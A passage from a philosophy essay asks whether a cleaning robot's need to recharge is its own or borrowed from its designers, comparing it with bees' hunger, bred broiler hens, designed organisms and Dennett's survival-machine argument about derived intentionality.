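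Preston revised the definition to cover talismans. An artefact's proper function is now an effect that helps to explain how people have used and reproduced things of its type, whether or not the effect ever occurs. Bamford objects with the example of a baldness lotion that never made hair grow or made anyone taller. Only hair growth is a phantom function of the lotion, and the difference can only be that people bought and sold it with hair growth in mind.

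Preston's partial answer is that intentions have a history too. People can intend to make plates only in a culture that already has plates, and an engineer who had never come across batteries would not have thought of a robot that recharges itself. This is a good reason not to treat the designer's intention as the starting point. But it doesn't show that we can leave the intention out, and the intention alone seems to explain what the lotion is for.

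### From evolved capacities to a docking routine

Millikan keeps the designer's intention in her account and explains it by natural selection. She relies on three technical terms, which are easiest to follow with her example of a chameleon.

The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. Millikan calls this a *relational* function, because the mechanism's job is to bring about a relation between something it produces and something already there. When the chameleon sits on brown earth, the mechanism temporarily acquires the *adapted* function of turning the skin brown. The brown colour then has the *derived* function of hiding the animal from predators. That exact shade has a function even if it has never appeared on a chameleon before, because the mechanism that produced it was doing its usual job.

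The account reaches the robot in several steps:

1. Humans evolved a capacity to form intentions and carry them out. It spread because our ancestors' intentions often enough brought about what they were intentions to do. Its function is relational, since its job is to make the world match whatever the intention specifies.
2. An engineer forms the intention that a robot should return to its dock when its charge is low. Her capacity now has the adapted function of producing something that makes the robot do this.
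3. She writes the routine. Its derived function is the next thing in the series, which is to bring the robot to the dock.
4. The routine has to steer the robot in whatever direction leads to the dock, so its function is relational as well. If the dock is to the left, the routine has the adapted function of turning the robot left, and the turn has the derived function of bringing it closer. Millikan allows this kind of nesting to go on indefinitely.
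5. If the company copies the routine into its next model because it worked, the copies also have docking as a *direct* function, from their own history of successful copying.

Bees have derived functions too, so the robot's functions are not inferior to the bee's just because they are derived. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of her dance indicates to the other workers which way to fly. Even if no bee in her lineage has ever danced at precisely that angle, the dance has the derived function of sending the others in that direction, for the same reason that the chameleon's new shade of brown has the function of hiding it.

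The series also continues past the dock. Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that a product inherits all of its producer's functions that come later in the same series. A bee's dance is therefore for bringing in nectar as well as for directing other bees. If our capacity for carrying out intentions evolved because it helped people survive and raise children, the docking routine would seem to inherit that function too. It sounds absurd to say that a robot docks to help its engineers survive and raise children, but perhaps no more absurd than saying that a bee dances to help her hive raise new queens.

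The evolutionary step is the weakest. Nobody can run an experiment like the leptin one on the capacity to form intentions, and it is only a reasonable guess that selection favoured this capacity because it did something as general as helping people achieve what they intended.

### Garson and Roloff on novelty

Critics have also doubted whether derived functions belong in the theory. Roloff reports that Garson, in a 2019 book, conceded that they can assign functions to new things but found them inelegant, because Millikan first denies direct functions to anything without a history of copying and then gives such things functions of a lower rank. Garson also thought the method had a limited range. A bee can report a new location by changing the angle of her dance, but no adjustment to the dance would let her communicate anything about communism.

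Roloff answers that derived functions are not an addition to the theory. The chameleon's mechanism was selected for matching the animal's color to its background, so it already has a relational function. Saying that its adapted function is to turn brown just describes that same function for a brown background. The communism example shows a limit of the bee's dance, not of derived functions in general. A mechanism for forming concepts of whatever a person has just come across could produce a concept of almost anything.

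Roloff has the stronger argument about elegance. Anyone who accepts selected effects must accept that selection sometimes favours a mechanism for producing a relation, and the rest of Roloff's argument follows from that. But Garson and Roloff were arguing about new traits and concepts rather than machines. In the paper on Goblot, Garson traces the functions of artefacts to the mental states of the people who make or use them, but leaves open how the functions and mental states must be connected. Roloff's defence helps with the robot only if our capacity for carrying out intentions is as open-ended as our capacity for forming concepts.

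### Four awkward robots

These accounts mostly agree about ordinary robots, so it is more useful to compare them on unusual ones.

Suppose an engineer builds a self-charging robot in her garage that works but is never copied. On the intention accounts, it has a function from the start, although Houkes and Vermaas would want her to have told someone how to use it. Millikan agrees that it has a function, since the function derives from the engineer's intention. Preston thinks a truly novel prototype has no proper function, only a *system function*, which is whatever it contributes to a larger system such as a household. On her view, if the motor burns out, the robot stops contributing and loses that function, so it has not malfunctioned. This is hard to believe, because when the engineer replaces the motor, she is surely repairing the robot, not giving it a function it lacked. She can also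 change the standard by deciding that the robot should do something else and rebuilding it accordingly.

Suppose that the routine has never worked, because the sensor cannot detect the dock. For McLaughlin and Neander, docking is still its function. Millikan agrees. She thinks the processes that produce a device sometimes go wrong and can leave it unable to do what it is for, and she counts allowing for this among the main attractions of derived functions. Houkes and Vermaas have more difficulty. Once the engineer learns that the routine cannot find the dock, she no longer believes that it has that capacity, so by their definition she can no longer ascribe the function to it. They can still call the robot defective if the maker's official plan for using it doesn't work. Any account that requires past success implies that the routine has no function to fail at, and Preston's phantom functions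 would help only if people went on copying it. A robot's routine, unlike a bee's hunger, can have a standard that nothing of its kind has ever met.

The mathematics of drives could not explain what was wrong with a robot that keeps its charge at 10 because an engineer mistyped 90, but the intention accounts can. The engineer meant the robot to keep its charge at 90, and it doesn't. Millikan would add that the parameter is malformed. She compares such cases to a mispronounced word, which keeps the function of the word the speaker was trying to say. In one respect the robot's standard is clearer than the bee's, because the engineer had one number in mind and the bee's standard is only a range.

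If she had chosen 10 on purpose because she mistakenly believed it was good for the battery, the number would match her intention. The robot would still be faulty, but only by the standard of the brief, which requires it to return to its dock.

A typing error can also become the standard. Suppose the low setting turns out to have an unexpected benefit, and the company keeps it in later models for that reason. Something similar happened with Post-it notes, according to Artiga. Their inventor was trying to make a very strong adhesive, and people reproduced the weak one because it was useful. On a selection account, the later robots would be working correctly at 10 and defective at 90. The standard can change in this way without anyone deciding to change it, as long as someone keeps making the robots.

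Finally, an owner might hide the dock so that the robot will roam the house all evening and entertain the cat. She is delighted when it fails to dock. If intentions are enough to create functions, hers should count as well as the engineer's. Preston makes this objection to Millikan, arguing that derived functions favour designers over users for no good reason. Houkes and Vermaas reply that a plan can be rational without being *proper*. A use is proper when society has institutionalised the plan for it, usually because recognised designers produced it. The owner's plan works very well, but it does not make a robot defective for finding its dock.

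Bamford's history of fire escapes in New York supports the view that an object's function depends on why it was installed. Tenants dried washing and slept on the escapes, and many were unusable in a fire, but they were there because building regulations required a way out. Their function remained escape, even though magistrates were reluctant to punish the people who cluttered them.

The example also shows that designers are not the only people with a say, since legislators imposed the requirement. Artiga suggests that a person's intentions can give an object a function only if she has some control over it. Merely deciding that the Eiffel Tower is a bird's nest does not give it that function. The cat's owner has some control over her robot, so on Artiga's account she gives it a more marginal function in addition to the one its maker gave it. The maker may also have control if it can send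 the robot new software. If enough customers bought robots for their cats and the company started building them for that purpose, entertaining cats would become a central function on Artiga's account and a proper function on Preston's.

The robot we started with is a much easier case than any of these. An engineer designed it to dock, the maker tells customers how to use it, and the company keeps copying the routine because it works. The robot has a norm on every account considered here, so it cannot differ from the bee by lacking one. But explaining how the robot came to have a norm does not settle whether the norm is its own.

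## When is a need borrowed from someone else?

Many people would say that the robot has merely borrowed its standard from whoever built it. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Paul Taylor, whom Moosavi quotes as claiming in 1986 that a machine's goals are "derivative" while a living thing's are "original".

Taylor, who cared more about plants than about machines, defended *biocentrism*, the view that all living things deserve moral consideration, including those that feel nothing, such as trees and fungi. Biocentrists point out that a tree's roots, leaves and bark work together to keep it alive, and conclude that water is literally good for the tree. Their critics reply that the parts of tools and machines work together too. Moosavi's example is a chef's knife, which has a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for fine cuts. People say that washing the knife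 by hand is good for it, but hardly anyone believes that the knife gains anything, so biocentrists have to explain how a tree differs from a knife.

Gary Varner answered that only evolved functions can give interests to a thing without feelings. The self-copying crystals are one problem for this view, and Moosavi adds that Varner never explains why the origin of a function should matter. A drought kills a plant in the same way whatever process gave the plant its roots. If the drought is bad for the plant, Varner needs to show why that depends on the plant's ancestry.

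Taylor's word looks more promising, because it concerns whose ends they are and not only how they arose. Unfortunately, "derivative" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "derivative"

Moosavi writes that John Basl and Ronald Sandler found two possible meanings in Taylor's claim. An end is *use-derivative* if the thing that has it exists only to serve someone else's purpose. Docking is use-derivative because companies make cleaning robots for customers who want clean floors. An end is *explanatory-derivative* if we cannot adequately explain it without mentioning someone else's ends or intentions. Docking is also explanatory-derivative because explaining it requires mentioning an engineer who wanted the robot to dock.

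Moosavi proposes another sense in which an end can be borrowed. Some ends count as ends only because of their relation to the ends of something else, and we can call these *status-derivative*. A car transports people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only transport is its function. Moosavi thinks this is because transport is the effect people want. Without people, a car could still move, make noise and pollute, but it would not be supposed to do any of these things. Moosavi says the same about the parts of an animal. A heart is for pumping, not for making a thumping sound, because pumping serves the animal's ends.

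An end can be explanatory-derivative (explaining it requires mentioning someone else's ends) without being status-derivative (counting as an end only because of theirs). Suppose a woman became a doctor because her parents steered her towards medicine. A full explanation of her ambition would have to mention theirs, but the ambition is still hers, and she could keep it even if they changed their minds. Basl and Sandler use a similar example of parental influence to argue that an end can come from someone else's intentions and still be one's own. Explanations of evolved traits also mention other creatures' ends. For instance, to explain why honeybees sting, we have to mention the animals that raid hives for honey.

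### Sheep, watermelons and hungry hens

People have bred Merino sheep for long wool that makes good textiles. Moosavi accepts that producing wool is a derivative end, which the sheep has only because of us. But the sheep also grows, keeps itself alive and reproduces, and these are its ends whether or not anyone wants wool. Basl and Sandler note that breaking a bred sheep's legs would be bad for the sheep even if we didn't care how it fared.

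The legs are an easy case because breaking them hurts, and everyone in this dispute thinks that an animal that can suffer has interests. A plant is a fairer test. Elselijn Kingma's *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology* describes seedless watermelons, which cannot reproduce, so growers recreate them by crossing two parent lines that have seeds. A seedless watermelon plant exists only because people like its fruit, but it needs water just as a wild plant does. If the wild plant's need is its own, it is hard to see how our liking for melons could stop the seedless plant's need from being its own.

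Chickens are a harder case because people have altered the drive itself. Broiler breeders are the parents of the chickens that people raise for meat. Companies select them for strong appetite and fast growth, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies*, because these traits produce meatier offspring. The offspring live six to eight weeks, but the parents live 60 to 70, long enough for obesity to damage their hearts, bones and fertility. Farmers therefore restrict the breeders' feed, sometimes to a third of what the birds would otherwise eat.

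Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, studied how hungry this leaves the birds. They gave 60 young females either the commercial ration, twice as much, or three times as much, which was close to what such birds eat when food is unlimited. Each bird then had eight chances, three days apart, to wade through water to a platform covered in wood shavings. Hens dislike wading, and the researchers made each crossing longer and deeper than the one before, from half a metre of shallow water to four metres of water deeper than the birds' legs were long.

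The researchers never put food on the platform because they wanted to avoid raising the birds' appetites with the sight or taste of it. The only reward was a chance to scratch and peck as if looking for food. Of the eight crossings, numbered from easiest to hardest, the hardest that birds on the commercial ration made was number 6.3 on average, compared with 2.3 for birds on double rations and 3.0 for those on triple rations. At the peak, the hungriest birds spent 87 per cent of their time on the platform foraging, compared with 11 per cent for the birds on triple rations.

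Underfed birds are generally more active, which may explain part of the difference, but it would not easily explain why they put up with deeper water to forage. Although the experiment measured motivation rather than feeling, it is good evidence that the birds' hunger is real and persistent.

The hen's hunger is about as derivative as an animal's drive could be, in the senses Basl and Sandler distinguished. She exists for our use, and we cannot explain the strength of her appetite without mentioning what the breeding companies wanted. Yet it would be bizarre to conclude that the hunger belongs to the companies, which wanted meat, when the hen is the one wading through the water.

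The hen's drive also conflicts with her need for a healthy weight. Eating as much as she wants would probably make her ill, but restricting her food leaves her hungry nearly all the time. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* points out that slower-growing breeds need milder restriction or none at all. People therefore bred this conflict into her. But we can call it a conflict only if what is good for the hen differs from what people selected her for.

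Kingma would add that selection by people is natural selection. Flowers evolved nectar that attracts bees, and nobody thinks the bees' involvement makes the nectar's function artificial. On this view, a Holstein cow's enormous milk yield has the biological function of getting humans to protect and breed her, and a broiler's oversized breast muscles have the function of pleasing us. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, objects that people, unlike bees, have intentions. Popa argues that breeders take over traits that already had functions and modify them to suit human interests.

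Kingma seems right about the process, since a gene spreads in the same way whether a bee or a farmer favours its carriers. Popa is right that a full explanation of the cow's milk yield has to include what farmers wanted. But this only makes the yield explanatory-derivative, and the hen's hunger shows that a drive can be explanatory-derivative without belonging to anyone else.

### Organisms without ancestors

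Breeders start with an animal that already has needs, but if an engineer built an organism from scratch, everything in it could be there for a human purpose. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, thinks such organisms force us to reconsider the belief that living things have interests and artefacts do not, because they would be both living things and artefacts.

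Sune Holm's *Organism and Artifact?* (2013) calls designed organisms *Paley organisms*, after William Paley, the theologian who argued that living things, like watches, must have had a designer. A designed bacterium might take in sugar through its membrane and use some of the energy to repair the membrane. Varner's view implies that this bacterium has no interests, because it has no evolved functions. On his view, acid poured on a dish containing both this bacterium and an ordinary one would harm only the ordinary one. Varner accepted that his argument did not cover every possible living thing, but it is awkward for the argument to exclude a bacterium that feeds and repairs itself.

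Kingma imagines a simple fluorescent cell that assembles itself successfully at the first attempt. Its makers would still have adapted a published recipe for an earlier cell, and that recipe would have come from many rounds of trial and error. She therefore thinks the new cell has a history of copying and selection, although the information passed through academic papers and human minds rather than DNA. She compares the cell to a soldier ant, which exists partly because of what earlier soldiers did for their queen, even though it does not descend from them.

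Varner could use this reply to argue that the designed bacterium has interests. But engineers also copy and improve robots, and Kingma herself concludes that functions in biology and engineering lie on a continuum. It is hard to see how Varner could define selection so that it includes the bacterium but excludes the robot.

Popa asks whose goals artificial life forms pursue. Her example is the xenobot, a tiny living machine that Kriegman and colleagues built from frog embryo cells in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm designed its shape for tasks such as moving around and carrying objects. Popa answers that these goals belong to the researchers, which seems right for carrying objects. But the frog cells also have to stay alive, and that need doesn't depend on what the researchers want.

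Organisms that work properly by dying are harder to assess. Kingma considers a designed immune cell that lets a virus infect it and then destroys itself along with the virus. Its designed function seems to conflict with its biological functions, which ought to help it survive and reproduce. Kingma answers that people decide which cells to make more of, and will choose those that self-destruct when infected. Self-destruction therefore helps such cells spread, much as a worker bee's fatal sting helps her colony.

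This removes the conflict between the two functions, but not the doubt about whether the cell has ends of its own. The cell has to maintain itself until the virus arrives, and its designers want it to do so only so that it will be ready to die. If survival is still one of its own ends, that can't be because of natural selection or the designers' purposes. We would have to look at how the cell maintains itself now, as Holm does for Paley organisms when he rejects selected effects in favour of organizational functions.

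### Basl's machines with interests

Basl draws a different conclusion from designed organisms. As Moosavi reconstructs his argument, these organisms' needs are their own, and no meaning of "derivative" separates the organisms from ordinary machines, so machines must have interests too.

The first step goes from selection to ends. Basl identifies a thing's ends with whatever selection favoured, as with the salmon, because a trait that selection favoured for doing something is there *for* doing it. The second step goes from ends to interests. Basl finds it intuitive that achieving its ends is good for a thing. People also select the designs of machines, so by the same argument machines have ends and interests too. Recharging would then be good for the robot, and getting stuck under the sofa would be bad for it.

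Basl admits that this is counterintuitive but thinks we can accept it because these interests have no moral importance. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. She seems to have no obligation to spare them. Plants and other organisms without feelings have the same kind of interests, so Basl concludes that theirs do not matter morally either. A review of Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the result as a dilemma for biocentrists. Rejecting Basl's account may leave them unable to explain how anything can be good for a plant, but accepting it forces them to give moral status to things nobody wants to give it to.

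Moosavi replies that we would react to the last woman in the same way if her machines had no interests at all. In earlier work, Basl argued that we need not worry about machines' interests because we usually use machines as their makers intended, and because our own psychological interests always come first. The owner who hid the robot's dock to entertain her cat did not use the robot as its maker intended. If the robot really has an interest in docking, it is not obvious why even her slightest whim should outweigh that interest.

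Moosavi also attacks both steps of the argument. The stick held against its rock and the self-copying crystals suggest that something can be there because of its effects without those effects being ends that could support interests. Even where there is an end, the thing that has it may not be the thing that benefits. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the person, not the eyes. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, but nothing is good for the routine itself.

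Broiler chickens are another reason to doubt that the kind of ends Basl describes are always good for the creature that has them. Kingma remarks that if biological functions defined a chicken's interests, its giant breast muscles would be in its interest, even though they can make walking hard. It is strange to count the muscles as a benefit to the bird at all, even if its feelings give it other, weightier interests, as Basl could reply.

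### Moosavi's argument from beneficiaries

Moosavi thinks Basl went wrong by trying to get a fact about what is good for something out of facts about what caused it. She starts instead from a *value-based* theory of function. McLaughlin shares Bedau's view that a function has to involve some good for someone or something, and even Wright has come round to a view of this kind. Moosavi then argues as follows:

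1. Living things are goal-directed, and their parts have functions.
2. Every function presupposes a beneficiary, which has a good of its own and gains when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anyone outside it.
4. The beneficiary of those functions cannot be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.

Basl thought that selection produces ends and that ends produce interests. It follows that every living thing has a good of its own. Moosavi thought that the organism's good comes first, and that the functions of its parts are only evidence that it has one.

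She supports the claim about outsiders by arguing that a lion or a tree would still seem goal-directed if there were no people. She also cites the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's observation that we can ask what a robot and its wheels are for, whereas we can ask what a bee's wings are for but it is odd to ask what the bee is for unless someone is using it. He explains this by saying that a thing has a function when its working benefits something else. Wings benefit the bee and robots benefit people, but the bee's activity does not have to benefit anyone else.

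The robot's charging routine obviously benefits its owner, who wants clean floors, so the robot's functions give us no reason to think that it has a good of its own. It might still have interests for some other reason, such as having feelings. But its need for charge could be borrowed, in the sense that the robot is supposed to charge only because of what people want from it.

### A robot that serves nobody

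Suppose the owner dies and nobody comes to the house. The robot goes on cleaning and recharging for months until it gets stuck under the sofa. No one is worse off, so if a function requires a living beneficiary, the robot has not failed at anything. Nothing about the robot changed when its owner died, which is a problem for the alternative view that it then became its own beneficiary.

Moosavi's wording allows a better answer, because she says that an artefact's functions depend on its serving our ends or on someone intending or expecting it to. The robot's maker intended it to be useful to people, so it can still fail by that standard in an empty house. The standard could then outlast the maker, as the wishes in a will can still bind people after the person who wrote it has died.

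However, this answer makes designed organisms harder for Moosavi to explain. An engineer intended the bacterium's membrane to serve her purposes, just as she might intend a robot's battery gauge to. Moosavi still thinks a synthetic organism has some ends that do not depend on us, so she needs to explain why the membrane has a function apart from the engineer's purposes and the gauge does not. Origin cannot explain the difference, because both came from an engineer. Moosavi may be relying on the fact that only the bacterium is alive, but the dispute is partly about why being alive should matter.

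In *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, Bruckner (2025) argues that a thing has a good of its own if it maintains and renews itself while adapting to its surroundings. An engine does not do this, because it cannot change its own oil. Bruckner accepts that some machines would qualify, such as an imagined self-driving car called Tessler that recharges itself, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a garage when it needs a part. He thinks driving off a cliff would be bad for a Tessler even if all humans had died.

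Bruckner and Moosavi disagree about what would be left once the people had gone. Bruckner concedes that his example will not persuade anyone with strong intuitions against machine welfare, and one can call the crash a failure without saying it was bad for the car, Tessler. Our cleaning robot is a weaker candidate because it can recharge but cannot repair itself. Bruckner's view matters for ownership because he thinks Tessler already had a good of its own while it was driving people to work, and that their deaths only make this easier to notice.

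Suppose an engineer, tinkering idly, builds a robot that serves no one and does nothing except find its charger. Moosavi can say either that charging is not a function of this robot, because nobody was meant to benefit, or that the robot itself is the beneficiary. She would presumably choose the first, since the second would give interests to a very simple machine. But then someone who thinks that only creatures with feelings can benefit from anything could treat a tree the same way. If nothing can be good for the tree, its roots have no function in the value-based sense, so there is no function from which to infer that the tree has interests.

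Moosavi anticipates the general objection that her premise about beneficiaries assumes what biocentrists are trying to prove, and she admits that it is not entirely wrong. She replies that philosophers of biology defend value-based theories of function for reasons unrelated to the moral status of plants. The premise also requires only that every function have *some* beneficiary, without specifying what it is. An opponent who already accepts that roots have functions of this kind would therefore learn something from the argument.

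The reply shows that Moosavi's argument is not circular, but it gives her opponents little reason to accept the premise. Under Millikan's theory, they can say that roots have a function and can malfunction without implying that anything is good for the tree. Moosavi grants that her argument depends on the value-based theory and cannot independently establish which things have interests. Still, it gives "derivative" a better meaning than the alternatives do. The robot's need for charge would be borrowed because its charging is supposed to serve someone else, not merely because someone built it.

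On this account, a bee's need for sugar is her own only if she doesn't have it for the benefit of someone or something else. We can rule out beekeepers, since wild honeybees live without them. The colony is a more serious candidate, because a worker spends much of her life feeding others. But many bee species are solitary, and a solitary bee needs sugar just as much. Even a solitary bee has genes, though, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that organisms exist to serve their genes in much the way that robots exist to serve us.

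## Are evolved needs borrowed from genes?

The comparison comes from Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), also a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*. The essay is about meaning rather than hunger. Philosophers call the way a thought or sentence is about something its *intentionality*. A written shopping list is about milk only because the shopper meant it to be, so its intentionality is *derived*. John Searle and others think that the shopper's own thought of milk has *original* intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else, and that computers have only the derived kind. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett answers that a list the shopper keeps in her head is in the same position as a list on paper. Both get their meaning from their role in a larger system, and natural selection designed the system in her head.

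### The robot and the sleeper

*Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) tells the story behind this claim in full. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to lie in a chamber that cools your body almost to absolute zero and wakes you in 2401. The chamber will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. A more expensive option is to put it inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for energy. Dennett notes that plants use the first strategy and animals the second.

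You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It competes for energy with robots carrying other sleeping people, and cheap parasitic robots may try to exploit it. It must therefore decide quickly, with poor information, which robots to cooperate with. You give it one ultimate goal, to keep you alive until 2401, and leave the rest to it. Over the centuries it takes on projects you never foresaw, some of which may last a hundred years and do you no good. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you for a different cause.

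Some philosophers would insist that the robot is still only an artefact, so any meaning in its internal states comes from you, however far it strays from your purposes. Dennett calls this position *client centrism*. He argues that it commits its supporters to an unwelcome conclusion about people, and we can set out the reasoning like this:

1. The robot's states have only derived meaning, because you designed it to preserve you.
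2. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes.
3. No difference between the two cases affects whose meaning it is.
4. Human thoughts therefore have only derived meaning too.

Dennett doesn't apply this argument to drives, but someone could. The robot's need for energy would be borrowed, because it needs energy to preserve the sleeper. Similarly, natural selection designed the bee to preserve her genes. If no difference between the robot and the bee matters, her need for sugar is borrowed too, and so is a human being's need for food.

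The argument does not automatically extend from meaning to drives. You can decide that "Paris" will now mean Boston, but you cannot decide that a robot will run without power. A designer can only give the robot the goal it needs power for. The argument about drives therefore works only if the bee's goals, such as staying alive, come from her genes as the robot's ultimate goal comes from the sleeper.

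### Two ways to take the conclusion

Someone who accepts the argument could conclude that no need is anyone's own, whether a robot's, a bee's or a person's. Or they could reject the first premise and hold that a need can be derived from something else and still belong to whoever has it.

Some of Dennett's remarks suggest the first reading. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a 1990 passage in which Dennett says that our genes, not we, are the "Unmeant Meaners". But it also quotes a 1987 passage in which he allows us to call our intentionality real, provided we recognise that it is derived. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett uses the phrase about unmeant meaners again to state what client centrists would have to say. He recommends the alternative, which is to accept that a sophisticated enough robot would have real intentionality, just as we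 do.

In *Postscript, 1994*, a short note on the original essay, Dennett (1994) does not choose between the readings. He was surprised that philosophers had dismissed the survival-machine idea as too radical, because he thought the biology behind it was uncontested: bodies are products of a process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. He thus defends the second premise but leaves open whether anything is our own. He also announces a forthcoming book, which was *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

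Dennett prefers the second reading because the giant robot has become partly autonomous by solving problems during its own lifetime. He gives a smaller example of a robot in a supermarket, with a note reminding it to buy a half-gallon of milk only if that costs less than two quarts. If engineers wrote the rule, its meaning derives from them, but the robot has a better claim to be the author if it worked out the rule from experience and can drop it.

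This reason works better for meanings than for needs. Dennett thinks that plants never reach this level of self-redesign, and that treating them purely as survival machines explains all their behaviour. If his reasoning applied to needs, a pea plant's need for water would be less its own than the giant robot's need for energy, and so would the needs of our cleaning robot, which never revises anything. But a newborn baby has not redesigned itself either, and nobody would say that its hunger belongs to someone else. The second reading may still be right about drives, for a different reason. The broiler hen's hunger was hers even though breeding companies had shaped it, and this did not depend on her becoming autonomous.

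### Genes without interests

The sleeper wants to wake up and will be worse off if she never does, whereas natural selection has no wants and a gene doesn't benefit from being copied. This difference seems to matter, and if it does, the third premise is false.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agrees that selection has no foresight. It can only filter the variations that arise, and nothing makes useful ones arise when organisms need them. But he thinks an engineer differs from selection only in degree. A dull engineer will adopt a good design if one happens to occur to her, and even a brilliant engineer may not think of the right design in time.

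That deals with the worry about intelligence, but the worry about interests remains, because even an unintelligent engineer wants her robot to work. On Moosavi's account, a need is borrowed if meeting it is supposed to serve someone else. A gene can be served only metaphorically, as Dennett seems to acknowledge by putting "interests" in quotation marks.

Dennett could answer that a need can be borrowed from something that only borrowed it. He concludes that derived meaning can come from other derived meaning, since the supermarket robot could write notes for other machines. This seems right about meaning, but people who call the robot's need borrowed are contrasting it with needs that belong fully to someone. If robots borrow their needs from people, people borrow theirs from genes, and genes have none of their own, then calling a need borrowed no longer distinguishes the robot from the bee.

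Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description of evolution would miss real patterns. But he thinks that appealing to Mother Nature's beliefs explains nothing, and that selection designs things only in the minimal sense that it fulfils its function. Design in this sense may be enough to give the bee's hunger a function, but it does not provide anyone to whom the hunger could belong.

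Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a different objection to the comparison. Dennett's example was a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is later moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. What counts as a mistake for the machine changes with its owners' wishes, and Dennett thought that Mother Nature's "plans" settle what counts as a mistake for an animal. Bennett objects that Mother Nature's plans are facts about the animal's origin, but the owners' wishes are not facts about the machine's. The sleeper is a better comparison than the machine's owner in Panama, because she cannot change her mind until 2401.

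Bennett also argues that we can say what an animal is after without knowing about evolution. Suppose an animal runs, climbs or swims in response to various smells and sounds, and all these episodes have in common is that each usually gets it food. We can then say that food is its goal, whatever its ancestors did. He adds that the test depends on how complex the behaviour is, not on whether an animal or an artefact produces it. The giant robot would pass, but a cleaning robot that only follows a signal from its dock would fail. So would a gene, since it doesn't try one way of getting copied and then another. Bennett allows that evolution as a whole resembles a goal-seeking system closely enough for talk of Mother Nature's plans to make sense. But we don't need to trace the bee's goal to her genes if we can find it in her own behaviour.

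### Does selection explain one bee's hunger?

Nanay doesn't think it matters much that natural selection lacks intentions, as long as it explains our minds the way a programmer's design explains a computer. But he doubts whether it does. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that selection cannot explain why any individual has the traits it has.

Nanay illustrates Sober's reasoning with a small family, adapted here to solitary bees. A mother has a daughter and a son. The daughter has a new mutation that makes her hungry before her sugar runs dangerously low. The son lacks the mutation and starves. The daughter survives and has a daughter of her own, who also gets hungry in time because she inherited the mutation that arose in her mother. She would have had the same hunger if her uncle had lived. Sober concludes that selection only eliminates, while mutation and inheritance explain the survivors'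 traits. He accepts, though, that selection can explain why a trait is common in a population.

Neander agrees with him about selection that only spreads an existing variant, as when the fastest-growing crystal takes over a pool without changing. She thinks cumulative selection, in which new changes build on earlier ones, is different. Suppose hunger requires two mutations, one for a sensor that detects low sugar and one that connects the sensor to the bee's flight. If one bee in a thousand has the sensor, a connecting mutation in a random bee has a one in a thousand chance of being useful. Once selection has spread the sensor to every bee, the connecting mutation will always occur in a bee that has one. The deaths of many uncles without sensors therefore help to explain how any bee got the complete drive.

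Sober could still reply that each bee got her hunger from her parents, and that selection only affected which bees were born. Nanay thought in 2006 that Neander's side looked rather weak, although he had argued for a version of it himself. In that version, cumulative selection can explain an individual's traits when resources are limited, presumably because the uncle's death could leave more food for the mother.

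Dennett may not have to settle this. Nanay points out that, for his argument, selection has to explain only why human beings in general have intentionality, not why any particular person does. If selection were purely negative, that would threaten even this explanation. But Neander seems right that a process that only filters can still make a complex drive far more likely to appear, if it filters repeatedly and new mutations keep arising among the survivors. This also fits Dennett's own admission that selection only filters.

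### From ancestral hearts to yours

Nanay's second objection would stand even if Neander were right. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his care with the coffee. So it is not enough for selection to be *part* of the explanation. When someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is sufficient to explain why it has that function. Selection would likewise have to be sufficient to explain whatever we are said to derive from it.

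The difficulty is that selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours. Their history can explain what your heart is for only if yours is the same type of thing, and Nanay argues that we cannot say what makes it the same type without going in a circle:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, we have used the function to explain the function.
- Shape will not do, because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
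- Common descent puts too much together. An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg.

On Nanay's view, even if we counted only recent ancestors, how far back we could go would still depend on function. The eagle's eyes are the same type of thing as the amphibian's, however long ago the amphibian lived. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference between the eyes and the forelimbs is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for flying.

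If this argument worked, it would undermine the selected-effects theory as well as Dennett's view, because the bee's hunger could no longer get its function from her ancestors' hunger. But a defender of the theory need not first decide whether a wing and a foreleg are the same type of trait. She can trace the line of copying back from the eagle's forelimbs and ask, as Godfrey-Smith does, what has kept them in place recently. The answer is flying for the eagle's forelimbs and walking for the amphibian's, so the forelimbs in one lineage can have different functions at different times.

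Dennett (1990) would also reject what the objection assumes about artefacts. He denies in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that an inventor has the final say over what a device is for. Someone who tries to make an alarm clock may produce something useful only as a paperweight, and an obsolete mainframe computer can become a boat anchor. If Dennett is right, a designer's intention isn't sufficient for a function either, and the contrast with selection disappears.

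Even if the contrast held, it would not show that the robot's need is borrowed and the bee's is not. A drive can have an outside explanation and still be the animal's own, as with the broiler hen.

### If a god had designed the bee

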